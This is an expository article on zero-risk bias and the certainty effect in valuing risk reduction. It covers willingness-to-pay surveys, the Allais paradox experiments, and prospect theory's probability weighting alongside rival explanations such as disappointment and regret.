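# Zero-Risk Bias and the Certainty Effect in Valuing Risk Reduction

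## What it means to value the removal of a risk

Zero-risk bias is a preference for removing one risk completely when another option would reduce total harm more. Psychologists and economists have studied it since the late 1980s, mostly with questionnaires about product safety, health and pollution. It matters for public policy because governments often choose between eliminating one risk and reducing several. Baron, Gowda and Kunreuther (1993) suggested in *Attitudes toward managing hazardous waste* that the bias is a psychological basis for Superfund, the American programme for toxic waste sites, which critics say spends too much on complete cleanups.

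Suppose a town has two unrelated hazards and money to deal with only one. Over the next decade, a road junction would cause 10 deaths on average, and a polluted well would cause 3. Rebuilding the junction would lower its expected deaths to 5, and closing the well would lower its expected deaths to zero.

| | Rebuild the junction | Close the well |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute reduction (deaths prevented) | 5 | 3 |
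| Relative reduction (share of that hazard's toll) | 50% | 100% |
| Residual risk from that hazard | 5 | 0 |
| Residual risk from both hazards | 8 | 10 |

Absolute reduction is the number of expected deaths a measure prevents, relative reduction is that number as a share of the deaths expected without the measure, and residual risk is the risk that remains after the measure. A council that wants to prevent the most deaths rebuilds the junction. If it closes the well instead, because that removes the largest share of a hazard, the expected number of deaths is higher by two.

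The share of a hazard that a project removes depends on how the hazard is defined. If the council treats both problems as a single category, "accidental deaths in town", then the junction works remove 38% of the toll and closing the well removes 23%, so the two rules agree. If it treats the junction as two approaches with 5 deaths each, and the works make one approach perfectly safe, then the junction project also brings a hazard to zero. The number of deaths is the same under every description. Closing the well eliminates only the well's risk, and the town still has 10 expected deaths at the junction.

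### Three claims under one name

People often use "zero-risk bias" for three different claims. The first is that people pay more for a reduction that brings a risk to zero than for an equal reduction that leaves some risk. The extra amount is the certainty premium. The second is that people would rather remove one risk than make a larger cut in total risk. Only this claim should be called zero-risk bias. The third, the certainty effect, is that people choosing between uncertain prospects give an outcome extra weight because it is certain, so their choices change when all the probabilities shrink in the same proportion.

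A person can show any one of these without the others, as three imaginary residents of the town illustrate.

Ana gives one point to each death prevented and a bonus point for reducing a hazard to zero. She therefore has a certainty premium, since reducing deaths at the well from 2 to 1 earns one point and reducing them from 1 to zero earns two. Fixing the well would prevent 3 deaths and eliminate the hazard, for a score of 4. Fixing the junction would prevent 5 deaths but leave some risk, for a score of 5, so she votes for the junction. Her bonus would have to exceed two points to change her vote and lead to more deaths.

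Ben scores a project by the percentage of the original toll that it removes. The junction gets 50 and the well gets 100, so he votes for the well and shows zero-risk bias. Yet he has no certainty premium, because each of the well's three deaths is a third of its toll and he values preventing the last as much as preventing the first. A measure that only cut the well's toll from three deaths to one would score 67, so he would rank that above the junction too.

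Carla counts deaths, gives each the same value and votes for the junction. But her choices about money show the certainty effect. She prefers a certain $100 to a 90% chance of $120, but a 9% chance of $120 to a 10% chance of $100. Her preference reverses even though the prizes are the same and both probabilities have been cut to a tenth.

So a finding that shoppers pay extra for a completely safe product does not show whether they would accept more deaths overall to eliminate one risk. That depends on how much extra value they place on reaching zero, as with Ana. Ritov, Baron and Hershey (1993), in *Framing effects in the evaluation of multiple risk reduction*, gave people options with the same overall reduction and described the changes as gains on the present situation. People preferred to reduce both risks equally, unless one could be eliminated. Choosing to eliminate one risk when the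 overall reduction is the same does not increase total harm, so the result suggests that people place extra value on zero but does not show zero-risk bias.

### Expected value, expected utility and independence

To call a preference a bias one needs a standard that it departs from. The simplest is expected value, the average payoff with each possible payoff weighted by its probability:

EV = p₁x₁ + p₂x₂ + … + pₙxₙ

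Here the x's are payoffs and the p's are their probabilities. A 90% chance of $120 has an expected value of 0.9 × $120 + 0.1 × $0 = $108. The same calculation gives expected deaths, with deaths in place of dollars.

Expected value treats every dollar alike, which is a poor description of what money does for people. Daniel Bernoulli made the point in 1738 with a lottery ticket that gives a 50% chance of 20,000 ducats and costs 9,000. The ticket is worth 10,000 ducats on average. It makes sense for a rich man to buy it and no sense for a pauper, because each further ducat is worth less to a person the more he already has. Expected utility takes account of this by replacing each payoff with its utility, a number for how strongly the person prefers that outcome:

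EU = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates the formula with a walker who must decide whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60%. Getting wet has a utility of 0, staying dry with the umbrella 5, and staying dry without it 10. Taking the umbrella gives 5 for certain, and leaving it gives 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it. If the utilities were 2, 4 and 8 instead, the outcomes would be in the same order, but taking the umbrella would give 4 and leaving it 4.4, so the walker should leave it. Utilities therefore have to reflect the size of the gaps between outcomes as well as their order.

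Expected utility leaves plenty of room for caution. Carla's choice of a sure $100 over a gamble worth $108 on average is perfectly consistent with it, provided that the last $20 matters less to her than the first. What she cannot do is switch when the probabilities shrink. The reason is the independence axiom, one of the assumptions on which expected utility rests: mixing two options with the same other option, in the same proportion, must not change which of them a person prefers. With ≻ for "the person prefers",

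if P ≻ Q, then αP + (1 − α)R ≻ αQ + (1 − α)R

for every option R and every probability α above zero. To apply this to Carla, let P be the sure $100, Q the 90% chance of $120, and R nothing at all. Roll a ten-sided die. If it lands on one, she gets whichever of P and Q she has chosen; on any other number she gets nothing. Choosing P now means a 10% chance of $100, and choosing Q means a 9% chance of $120. The nine losing faces are identical either way, so they give her no reason to change her mind. The algebra leads to the same place. If nothing has a utility of zero, her first choice implies that u(100) is greater than 0.9 × u(120). Her later choice implies that 0.1 × u(100) is less than 0.09 × u(120), which after multiplying both sides by ten is the exact opposite.

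Zero-risk bias violates a simpler standard that doesn't depend on any axiom about gambles. For anyone who counts each death equally, preventing 5 is better than preventing 3. Baron and colleagues call this standard consequentialist, the principle of bringing about the best overall consequences. But a resident who thinks the town owes more to people who drink its water than to people who speed through its junction does not count the deaths equally, so she may choose the well without making a mistake.

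### Why equal steps should be worth nearly the same

The certainty premium needs a standard of its own, and it comes from willingness to pay: the largest sum a person would give up for a stated improvement, such as a lower risk. Take one person with income w who faces a probability p of an injury. Write h(w) for her utility when healthy and s(w) for her utility when injured. Her willingness to pay for a cut of size r is the sum V that leaves her exactly as well off as before:

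(1 − p + r) h(w − V) + (p − r) s(w − V) = (1 − p) h(w) + p s(w)

For a very small cut, V is close to r multiplied by a rate:

[h(w) − s(w)] / [(1 − p) h′(w) + p s′(w)]

The numerator is what she gains by avoiding the injury. The denominator is the expected value to her of one more dollar, where h′ and s′ are the value of an extra dollar when she is healthy and when she is injured. The starting risk p appears only in the denominator, and it barely affects the result when it is a few in 10,000. At risks this small, she should therefore be willing to pay about twice as much for twice the reduction, whatever the starting risk.

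Each successive equal reduction in a risk is worth slightly less to a person than the one before. Viscusi, Magat and Huber (1987), in *An Investigation of the Rationality of Consumer Valuations of Multiple Health Risks*, give two reasons. A person who has already paid for some safety has less money to spend on more. She is also more likely to stay healthy, and they assume that a dollar is worth more to a healthy person than to an injured one, so she is less willing to spend it.

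An example shows how slight the decline is. A person has an income of $40,000, and her utility when healthy is the natural logarithm of her income. The injury would leave her half a unit below her starting utility and with no use for extra money, an extreme assumption that exaggerates the decline. She then values safety at about $20,000 per injury avoided. If her risk falls from 15 in 10,000 to zero in three equal steps, the steps are worth $10.01, $10.00 and $9.98 to her. A person who pays $15 for the last step pays about 50% more than the model predicts, and the model predicts a slight fall in value at that step rather than a rise.

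The near-equality does not extend to large risks. *Valuing non-marginal changes in mortality and morbidity risk* (Herrera-Araujo, Rheinberger and Hammitt, 2022) describes the dead-anyway effect, in which people are willing to pay more for a risk reduction when the starting risk is high, because someone who will probably die has little reason to keep their money. This effect makes the first reductions from a high risk more valuable, so it cannot explain a premium on the last reduction, to zero.

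### How surveys measure willingness to pay

Shops seldom sell the same product at different levels of safety, so researchers mostly rely on stated-preference surveys, in which an interviewer describes a risk and a way to reduce it, then finds out how much the respondent would pay. Viscusi and colleagues used a common version, contingent valuation. Their interviewers showed each person a household product with its price and injury risk, described a safer formula that worked just as well, and asked whether the person would pay more for it and, if so, how much more at most. The interviewers also checked whether people had imagined that their purchase would protect other households. They corrected anyone who had and asked again, which kept altruism out of the figure.

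Researchers calculate the certainty premium by subtraction. Suppose a respondent would pay $10 to reduce a risk from 15 to 10 in 10,000, $20 to reduce it from 15 to 5, and $35 to eliminate it. The three successive reductions are worth $10, $10 and $15 to her, so her certainty premium is $5, the difference between the last two. She never states that figure, and any error in her larger answers affects it directly.

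Survey estimates of the value of reducing a risk are prone to considerable error. In *Paired Comparison and Contingent Valuation Approaches to Morbidity Risk Valuation*, Magat, Viscusi and Huber (1988) found across four applications that people put higher values on avoiding illness and injury when they compared products in pairs than when they answered contingent-valuation questions. A more basic problem is that many respondents barely react to the size of the risk reduction. Economists check for this with a scope test, which in its strong form requires values to rise nearly in proportion to the reduction and in its weak form requires only some statistical relation between the two. In a 2011 analysis by Lindhjem and colleagues, cited by Herrera-Araujo and colleagues, fewer than 20% of 405 studies valuing reductions in the risk of death passed even the weak test.

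Explaining risks carefully seems to make people's valuations more sensitive to the size of a risk reduction. *Age, Health and the Willingness to Pay for Mortality Risk Reductions* reports a 1999 computer survey of 930 people in Hamilton, Ontario. They practised with grids of coloured squares that represented risks of death and answered test questions about probability before any question about money. Those who saw larger risk reductions were willing to pay more on average than those who saw smaller ones, and the researchers attribute this difference to the training.

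Scope failures can produce what looks like a certainty premium. A respondent who cannot feel the difference between a risk of 10 in 10,000 and one of 5 in 10,000 will offer little for that reduction. Her offers would still jump when the risk falls to zero, even if she attached no special value to zero, because it is the only risk level on the card that she understands.

### Where the findings came from

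Research on this subject began with gambles. In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais published a pair of choices in which many people's answers conflict with the independence axiom. Kahneman and Tversky (1979), in *Prospect Theory*, attributed such answers to the certainty effect and proposed a rival to expected utility, in which people choose by decision weights that may differ from the probabilities. Viscusi and colleagues surveyed shoppers about insecticide and toilet bowl cleaner in 1987, and in 1993 Baron and colleagues asked judges, legislators, executives and others to choose between landfill cleanups. The names for these effects were already being confused in the landfill paper, which cites the shoppers' answers as earlier evidence of a "zero risk" bias, although the shoppers had only put prices on safer products and none had to give up a larger reduction in risk to get to zero.

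## The certainty effect in choices between gambles

Maurice Allais meant his 1953 problems as thought experiments in which readers would notice that their own choices broke the rules of expected utility. The best known consists of two choices. The first is between 100 million francs for certain and a gamble with a 10% chance of 500 million, an 89% chance of 100 million and a 1% chance of nothing. The second is between an 11% chance of 100 million and a 10% chance of 500 million. Many people take the certain 100 million in the first choice and the 10% chance of 500 million in the second. Each answer seems sensible on its own, since a 1% chance of losing a fortune looks frightening and the difference between 10% and 11% seems small.

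### The common-consequence problem

To see the conflict, imagine an urn with 100 numbered balls, from which someone draws one. The payoffs are in millions of francs.

| | Balls 1–89 | Balls 90–99 | Ball 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice: certain 100 million | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| First choice: gamble | 100 | 500 | 0 |
| Second choice: 11% chance of 100 million | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Second choice: 10% chance of 500 million | 0 | 500 | 0 |

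Within each choice, the first 89 balls pay the same whichever option a person picks. Economists call this shared part the common consequence. The two choices are identical on the remaining eleven balls, where one option pays 100 million on all eleven and the other pays 500 million on ten and nothing on the last.

The independence axiom turns this observation into a rule. Let P be 100 million for certain, and let Q be a gamble with a 10/11 chance of 500 million and a 1/11 chance of nothing. All four options are mixtures of P or Q with something else:

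certain 100 million = 0.11 P + 0.89 (100 million)

gamble = 0.11 Q + 0.89 (100 million)

11% chance of 100 million = 0.11 P + 0.89 (nothing)

10% chance of 500 million = 0.11 Q + 0.89 (nothing)

Someone who prefers P to Q must therefore take the certain 100 million and then the 11% chance, while someone who prefers Q must take the gamble and then the 10% chance. Neither preference leads to the popular pair of answers.

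The utilities give the same result. A person who takes the certain 100 million reveals that

u(100) > 0.10 u(500) + 0.89 u(100) + 0.01 u(0)

and subtracting 0.89 u(100) from both sides leaves

0.11 u(100) > 0.10 u(500) + 0.01 u(0).

If she then takes the 10% chance of 500 million, she reveals that

0.10 u(500) + 0.90 u(0) > 0.11 u(100) + 0.89 u(0)

and subtracting 0.89 u(0) from both sides leaves

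0.10 u(500) + 0.01 u(0) > 0.11 u(100),

the exact opposite. The contradiction holds whatever utilities she attaches to the three amounts, so no degree of caution about money can explain her answers.

### The common-ratio problem

Another of Allais's examples has the same structure as Carla's choices between $100 and $120. A person can prefer 100 million francs for certain to a 98% chance of 500 million, yet prefer a 0.98% chance of 500 million to a 1% chance of 100 million. Economists call this reversal the common-ratio effect because both probabilities are divided by the same number, here 100.

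Kahneman and Tversky's version offered a choice between 3,000 Israeli pounds for certain and an 80% chance of 4,000, then a choice between a 25% chance of 3,000 and a 20% chance of 4,000. The second choice divides both probabilities in the first by four, so the independence axiom requires the same preference in both, as it did for Carla. Taking the certain 3,000 implies that u(3,000) is greater than 0.80 u(4,000), while taking the 20% chance of 4,000 implies that it is smaller.

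Kahneman and Tversky asked about imaginary money. Their respondents answered as follows, with each pair of rows showing two choices that ought to agree.

| Safer option | Riskier option | Respondents | Chose safer | Chose riskier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 for certain | 33% chance of 2,500, 66% chance of 2,400, 1% chance of nothing | 72 | 82% | 18% |
| 34% chance of 2,400 | 33% chance of 2,500 | 72 | 17% | 83% |
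| 3,000 for certain | 80% chance of 4,000 | 95 | 80% | 20% |
| 25% chance of 3,000 | 20% chance of 4,000 | 95 | 35% | 65% |
| 90% chance of 3,000 | 45% chance of 6,000 | 66 | 86% | 14% |
| 0.2% chance of 3,000 | 0.1% chance of 6,000 | 66 | 27% | 73% |

The last pair is hard to explain by certainty alone, because the preference reverses just as sharply even though none of the options is certain. Kahneman and Tversky explained all three reversals with decision weights that do not rise in proportion to probability. The extra weight people give to certainty is one part of that pattern.

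### Designs that produce the effect and designs that reverse it

Most economists considered the Allais pattern reliable by the 1980s, but later evidence is more mixed. Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko (2022), in *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox*, reanalysed data from 81 common-consequence experiments and called the result fragile. They then reanalysed common-ratio experiments, with 14,909 pairs of answers, in *How common is the common-ratio effect?* (Blavatskyy, Panchenko and Ortmann, 2022). For each experiment, they compared how many people violated expected utility in the usual direction with how many violated it in the reverse direction, by refusing the certain option but taking the safer option once nothing was certain.

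| Problem | Experimental designs | Usual effect | No systematic effect | Reverse effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common consequence | 81 | 46.9% | 33.3% | 19.8% |
| Common ratio | 143 | 59.4% | 30.1% | 10.5% |

These percentages would have been different if researchers had chosen other designs. The two studies give good evidence of which features of a design matter.

The size of the prizes is one factor in how often people show the usual Allais reversal. In Huck and Müller's large survey of the Dutch public, one of the experiments that Blavatskyy and colleagues tabulated, 34% of people showed the reversal when the prizes were imaginary and worth several million dollars. With a top prize of about $28, 15% did when the money was imaginary and 19% when it was real, so the amount mattered more than whether anyone was paid. Large real payments raise the rate of reversals in the common-consequence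 meta-study but lower it in the common-ratio one. Both meta-studies have little data on such payments because researchers can rarely afford them. The median top prize in the common-ratio experiments with real money was $34.

The way gambles are described also strongly affects how often people reverse. When John Conlisk gave 236 people the standard Allais questions in 1989, 44% reversed in the usual direction and 7% in the other. When he described the same gambles to another 212 people as a sequence of stages, the figures were 11% and 17%. In the common-ratio data, listing the probabilities directly instead of in stages raises the chance of a reversal by about 21 percentage points.

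The numbers in the problem also matter. People reverse more often when the middle prize is close to the top prize, so that they give up little by choosing the certain option. The common-consequence effect also depends on how the gamble divides the risk. Allais moved 11 percentage points of probability away from the middle prize, ten to the top prize and one to nothing. In experiments that divide the probability about evenly, the opposite pattern is common. In a 2016 experiment with a 20% chance of the top prize and a 25% chance of nothing, 3% of people showed the usual reversal and 56% showed the opposite. The ratio itself has the strongest influence on the common-ratio effect. Lowering it from 0.25 to Allais's 0.01 adds about 13 percentage points to the effect.

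Kahneman and Tversky's common-consequence question combined most of the features that favour the effect. The money was imaginary, the prizes were 2,400 and 2,500, the question listed the probabilities directly, and the gamble was 33 times as likely to pay the top prize as to pay nothing. The published percentages are also inconsistent. When Blavatskyy and colleagues reconstructed the individual answers, they got minus three people for one of the four possible patterns, which they attributed to rounding or a reporting error.

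### How random error can imitate a preference

People often answer the same question differently on different days. Graham Loomes argued in 2005 that such errors could inflate the common-ratio effect, because shrinking the probabilities also shrinks the difference between the options.

Suppose everyone truly prefers the certain 3,000 to the 80% chance of 4,000 by 4 units of utility, but each person's judgement is off by a random amount that follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 4 units. Then 84% will choose the certain 3,000. Dividing both probabilities by four reduces the margin to 1 unit, and if the errors stay the same size, only 60% will choose the 25% chance of 3,000. If a person's two errors are unrelated, about 34% of people will show the common-ratio reversal and 10% the opposite one. An experimenter would report a certainty effect even though everyone's preferences obey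 expected utility.

The same errors can produce the reverse effect. If everyone slightly prefers the gamble, a smaller margin between the options leads more people to choose the safer one by mistake. McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2022) prove in an appendix to *Distinguishing Common Ratio Preferences from Common Ratio Effects Using Paired Valuation Tasks* that the direction depends on whether the certain sum is above or below the amount at which a person would be indifferent. This fits the finding that people reverse more often when the middle prize is close to the top one. However, if everyone shares the same preference, errors can move the answers towards an even split but not past it, and 65% of Kahneman and Tversky's respondents took the 20% chance of 4,000. If preferences are mixed, errors could move the answers somewhat past an even split.

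As a remedy, McGranaghan and colleagues propose asking participants for amounts instead of choices. A participant states what certain sum would be as good as an 80% chance of 4,000, and then what prize would make a 25% chance of winning it as good as a 20% chance of 4,000. Under expected utility, the two amounts should match. Errors will make the answers vary, but under common assumptions they will not make one amount higher than the other on average. In an online experiment with 900 participants, the researchers found no systematic common-ratio preference.

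Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026) dispute that result in *Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*, arguing that valuation tests are themselves biased and have little predictive power under standard expected-utility assumptions. McGranaghan and colleagues separately argue that paired choices reveal little about preferences without strong assumptions about how people make errors, which would apply to the famous results as much as to the failures.

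*Connecting Common Ratio and Common Consequence Preferences* (McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues, 2026) covers both of Allais's problems over a wide range of prizes and probabilities, and reports regularities that none of the leading alternatives to expected utility can explain. According to an earlier summary of this work from Caltech, common-ratio preferences were small but statistically significant, and common-consequence preferences ran systematically in the reverse direction. If that holds up, the two problems do not share a single cause, so a general taste for certainty cannot explain both.

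Practice seems to reduce violations of the independence axiom. Dohmen and Gerasimou (2024), in *Learning to Maximize (Expected) Utility*, gave 308 people in Britain and Germany the same 15 decisions five times, without feedback. By the last round, 40% made choices fully consistent with expected utility, nearly twice the share in the first. Every lottery had three possible prizes, so the experiment tested the axiom only where nothing was certain and provides little direct evidence about the appeal of certainty. The early answers were also not necessarily mistakes. Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, compared three methods of detecting poor choices between gambles and found that they identify different choices as poor.

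Even where the common-ratio effect is real, it may be small. In *Decision theory and the "almost implies near" phenomenon*, Chambers and Echenique (2026) used a standard model of people who show the effect to calculate how much Kahneman and Tversky's problem would have to change to remove it. Raising the chance of winning 3,000 from 25% to 27% was enough. Most respondents can therefore reverse their choices even when the effect is this small.

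### Seeking certainty or avoiding nothing

In Allais's first choice, the 100 million is certain, and it is the only one of the four options that cannot leave a person with nothing. For decades, researchers attributed its appeal to certainty, although the standard questions cannot separate the effects of these two features. Incekara-Hafalir, Kim and Stecher (2020), in *Is the Allais Paradox Due to Appeal of Certainty or Aversion to Zero?*, designed an experiment that separates them.

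The researchers kept Allais's probabilities but varied the common consequence, the amount that both options paid with a probability of 89%. For the remaining 11%, the safer option paid $8, while the gamble paid $10 with a probability of 10% and nothing with a probability of 1%. Participants made six choices, with the common consequence set at $0, $5, $8, $10, $16 and $20.

The safer option guarantees $8 only when the shared amount is $8, but it rules out getting nothing whenever the shared amount is above zero. The two explanations therefore predict different answers from someone who shows the Allais reversal.

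| Shared amount | $0 | $5 | $8 | $10 | $16 | $20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawn to certainty | gamble | gamble | safer | gamble | gamble | gamble |
| Avoiding nothing | gamble | safer | safer | safer | safer | safer |

Expected utility theory predicts the same answer all six times, and 52% of the 96 participants answered that way. Another 14% followed the pattern expected from avoiding a chance of winning nothing, which Incekara-Hafalir and colleagues call the zero effect. Nobody followed the pattern expected from the certainty effect. The share showing the zero effect was about the same whether payments were real or imaginary, and whether the gambles were set out in a table or in sentences.

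On the two choices in the original Allais problem alone, 26 people reversed in the usual direction and 9 in the other. Thirteen of the 26 showed the zero effect, and without them the imbalance was no longer statistically significant. In further tests, the experimenters replaced the zero payoff with $1 and concluded that people were reacting to zero itself, not simply to a small payoff.

This is good evidence that avoiding the chance of getting nothing causes some Allais reversals, but it rests on 13 people's choices involving small sums. The test for the certainty effect was also strict, since it would have missed someone with a mild preference for certainty who deviated on one of the six choices. About a third of the participants gave answers that fitted none of the predicted patterns. The zero effect also cannot explain every reversal. In Kahneman and Tversky's choice between a 90% chance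 of 3,000 and a 45% chance of 6,000, preferences reverse when the probabilities shrink. Neither certainty nor the avoidance of zero can explain this, because both options can leave a person with nothing.

### From money to safety

In safety choices, it is harder to tell whether people are seeking certainty or avoiding the worst outcome. If the only possible outcomes are injury and no injury, a treatment with no chance of injury also has a certain result. To separate the two motives, a researcher would need something like a drug that never causes the injury but takes an unpredictable time to work. If people valued it as highly as a drug with a fixed recovery time, they would be attracted by the absence of injury rather than by certainty.

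Money gambles also don't involve the sacrifice that defines zero-risk bias, which is accepting more total harm in order to eliminate one risk. A person who takes Allais's certain 100 million francs gives up 39 million on average, but this may be sensible because an extra franc matters less to someone who is already rich. A council that counts all deaths equally has no such reason to close the well and accept two more deaths overall. The gambles also don't measure a certainty premium, because nobody in them puts a price on safety.

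Reversals are most common when the prizes are very large and hypothetical. The stakes in a survey about fatal risks are also large and have to be hypothetical, so a certainty effect that appears only with imaginary millions might carry over to the survey. But the survey answers might not show what people do when the danger is real.

The largest difference is that safety decisions are mostly about losses. Kahneman and Tversky asked the same 95 people about losing money, and 92% preferred an 80% chance of losing 4,000 to losing 3,000 for certain. When the choice was between a 20% chance of losing 4,000 and a 25% chance of losing 3,000, only 42% preferred to risk the larger loss. Certainty made a loss less acceptable, just as it had made a gain more attractive. The preference for gambling on a loss may depend on the stakes being imaginary. Blavatskyy and colleagues cite work by Laury and Holt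 in which being cautious over gains and gambling over losses was no longer the most common response once the money was real. But if the pattern is genuine, certainty gives people a reason both to buy safety and to avoid paying for it. A family that pays $200 to remove a fire hazard gets certain protection from that hazard but also a certain loss of $200, and experiments with money gambles do not show which will matter more to them.

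## Probability weighting and rival explanations

Under expected utility, a family deciding whether to pay for the removal of a fire hazard weights the fire by its probability. Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory replaces the probability with a decision weight. If the fire would cost $4,000 and has probability p, the value of the hazard to the family is

w(p) × v(−4,000)

where v measures how good or bad a gain or loss feels compared with the present situation, and w converts probabilities into weights. An impossible event has a weight of 0 and a certain event has a weight of 1. Between those ends, the weight can be higher or lower than the probability.

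### The shape of the weighting function

Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, had 25 graduate students choose between gambles and sure sums of imaginary money over three one-hour sessions. They described the answers with the function

w(p) = p^g / (p^g + (1 − p)^g)^(1/g)

If g is 1, weights equal probabilities, and a lower g bends the curve more. The median estimate of g was 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. With g = 0.69, a 1% chance of a loss has a weight of 0.04, a 5% chance 0.11, a 50% chance 0.45 and a 95% chance 0.85. Small probabilities therefore count for more than under expected utility, and moderate and large ones count for less.

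The probability weighting curve is steep near 0 and near 1 and flatter in between. Tversky and Kahneman attribute this to diminishing sensitivity, meaning that a change matters less to people the further it is from a natural boundary. Impossibility and certainty are both boundaries, so raising the chance of a prize from 0% to 10%, or from 90% to 100%, matters more to people than raising it from 30% to 40%.

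Other formulas give a similar shape. Prelec (1998), in *The Probability Weighting Function*, proposed

w(p) = exp(−(−ln p)^a)

with a between 0 and 1. Both functions imply a certainty premium, as equal cuts in the chance of a loss show.

| Cut in the chance of loss | Weight removed, Tversky and Kahneman (g = 0.69) | Weight removed, Prelec (a = 0.65) |
|---|---|---|
| 20% to 15% | 0.040 | 0.036 |
| 15% to 10% | 0.047 | 0.040 |
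| 10% to 5% | 0.059 | 0.049 |
| 5% to 0 | 0.111 | 0.130 |

The last step, to zero risk, removes nearly twice as much decision weight as the one before it under Tversky and Kahneman's function, and more than two and a half times as much under Prelec's. But the weight removed by each earlier step also grows as the risk falls, so on this account the appeal of risk reductions rises gradually and is greatest at the step to zero.

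The functions differ much more for the tiny risks that matter in product safety. Under Tversky and Kahneman's formula, cutting a risk from 5 in 10,000 to zero removes 1.65 times as much weight as cutting it from 10 to 5 in 10,000. Under Prelec's formula, with the same settings as in the table, the ratio is about four. Tversky and Kahneman claimed a good fit only for probabilities between 5% and 95%, and warned that people may either greatly overweight very small probabilities or ignore them. These estimates make a premium for eliminating a tiny risk plausible but are a poor guide to its size.

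Weighting can also produce zero-risk bias, but only if people consider each hazard separately. Suppose a homeowner has a 10% chance of losing $4,000 to a fire and a 4% chance of losing $4,000 to a flood, but never both. Halving the fire risk lowers its decision weight by 0.059, while eliminating the flood risk lowers its weight by 0.097. She would therefore eliminate the flood risk, although this reduces her total chance of a loss by 4 percentage points instead of 5. If she added the two probabilities before weighting them, she would halve the fire risk, because that cuts her total risk from 14% to 9% instead of 10%.

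The 1992 version of prospect theory has a further rule for gambles with several possible losses. The weight of each loss is w of the chance of doing at least that badly, minus w of the chance of doing worse. If a die roll could cost someone $5, $3 or $1, each with a probability of one in six, the weight on losing $3 is w(1/3) − w(1/6). With this rule, the theory never predicts that people will prefer a gamble that is plainly worse than another. Economists call this requirement dominance, and the 1979 version did not always satisfy it.

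### Certain gains and certain losses

The certainty effect for gains comes from the end of the probability weighting curve where a prize's probability reaches 1, while the premium for removing a harm comes from the end where the harm's probability reaches 0. The two are easy to confuse because both make people pay for a guarantee.

For gains, the main cause is that people underweight probabilities just below 1. With g = 0.61, an 80% chance has a weight of only 0.61. Tversky and Kahneman's median estimates also imply that 3,000 is worth 78% as much to a person as 4,000, so she prefers a certain 3,000 to an 80% chance of 4,000. But the weight of a 20% chance, 0.26, is only about a tenth lower than that of a 25% chance, 0.29, so she prefers a 20% chance of 4,000 to a 25% chance of 3,000.

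People pay extra to eliminate a risk of harm entirely because they overweight small probabilities. The medians from the 1992 experiment show how people weight probabilities near zero and near one.

| | 5% chance | 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Winning $100 was as good as a sure gain of | $14 | $78 |
| Losing $100 was as bad as a sure loss of | $8 | $84 |

The average payoffs are $5 and $95. People valued an unlikely prize above its average payoff and a likely prize below it. They would also pay more than the average loss to avoid an unlikely loss, but less than the average to avoid a likely one. Tversky and Kahneman called this the fourfold pattern, and 22 of the 25 students showed the full pattern.

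Other gambles in the experiment show how much people valued the last percentage point. Raising the chance of winning $200 from 90% to 99% added $57 to the gamble's median value, or about $6 a point, and raising it from 99% to 100% added $12. Lowering the chance of losing $200 from 10% to 1% was worth $20, or about $2 a point, and removing the last 1% was worth $3. These are medians from 25 people whose answers to repeated questions differed a good deal between sessions, so the $3 is a rough figure.

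When a loss is likely, people's dislike of certain losses makes them less willing to pay for safety. By Tversky and Kahneman's estimates, a sure loss of $100 feels as bad as a 64% chance of losing $200, an average loss of $128. If the family with the fire hazard faced a 5% chance of the $4,000 fire, the estimates imply that it would pay up to about $330 to remove an average loss of $200. If the chance were 80%, it would pay only up to about $2,530 to remove an average loss of $3,200. Prospect theory therefore explains why people overpay to eliminate small risks and put off paying to deal with large ones.

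### Disappointment and regret

People may value certainty because a sure thing cannot disappoint them. In a simple model that David Bell proposed in 1985, a person compares what happens with the average result she expected, and a bad surprise hurts more than an equal good surprise pleases. The effective weight on a harm with probability p is then

p + k p(1 − p)

where k measures how much stronger disappointment is than elation. This also makes the last step to zero the most valuable, but only slightly. With k = 0.5, the step from 5% to zero is worth about 3.5% more than the step from 10% to 5%, compared with 90% more under Tversky and Kahneman's function.

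The two accounts differ more sharply when losses are likely. A sure loss involves no disappointment, so Bell's model implies that people will choose a certain loss of 3,000 over an 80% chance of losing 4,000. In Kahneman and Tversky's survey, 92% preferred the gamble. Disappointment might add to a premium for safety, but this simple model of it cannot explain how people respond to losses in general.

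In regret theory, people compare what they get with what the other option would have paid, so someone who turns down a certain fortune and wins nothing suffers because she could have had the fortune. That seems to explain the Allais choices, but only if people think of the two gambles as separate draws. If the same draw decides both, regret theory implies that any event with the same payoff under both options does not affect the choice, as in expected utility theory.

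Tversky and Kahneman tested regret theory by offering 156 money managers bets on the next day's change in the Dow Jones index. One bet paid $25,000 whatever happened. The other paid $25,000 if the change was below 30 points, nothing if it was between 30 and 35, and $75,000 if it was above 35. The managers then faced the same bets with the shared $25,000 removed, so both paid nothing below 30 points. Regret theory predicts the same preference in both problems, but 53% chose the certain $25,000 in the first and the chance of $75,000 in the second. In a similar test with bets on a football game, 46% of 98 Stanford students made the same switch.

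### A separate value for certainty

Ulrich Schmidt, and later James Andreoni and Charles Sprenger, proposed that people use one utility function for certain outcomes and another for uncertain ones. In the simplest case, a certain outcome gets a fixed bonus b:

value of x for certain = u(x) + b

value of a gamble = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

The most literal form of a taste for certainty is a fixed bonus for eliminating a risk. If money is of roughly constant value, equal cuts in a risk should be worth the same amount, except that the last one also brings the bonus. The bonus should not depend on the size of that last cut, so a person who pays $5 extra to remove the last 5 in 10,000 should also pay $5 extra to remove the last 1 in 10,000. Under probability weighting, by contrast, the premium shrinks as the last cut gets smaller. Because no safety measure makes the rest of a person's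 life certain, the bonus can matter only if she thinks about one hazard at a time.

The gamble data count against this theory. It implies that people obey the independence axiom whenever none of the options is certain, but Kahneman and Tversky found a large preference reversal between gambles that were all uncertain. Incekara-Hafalir and colleagues found nobody whose six choices fit the pattern expected from a preference for certainty alone.

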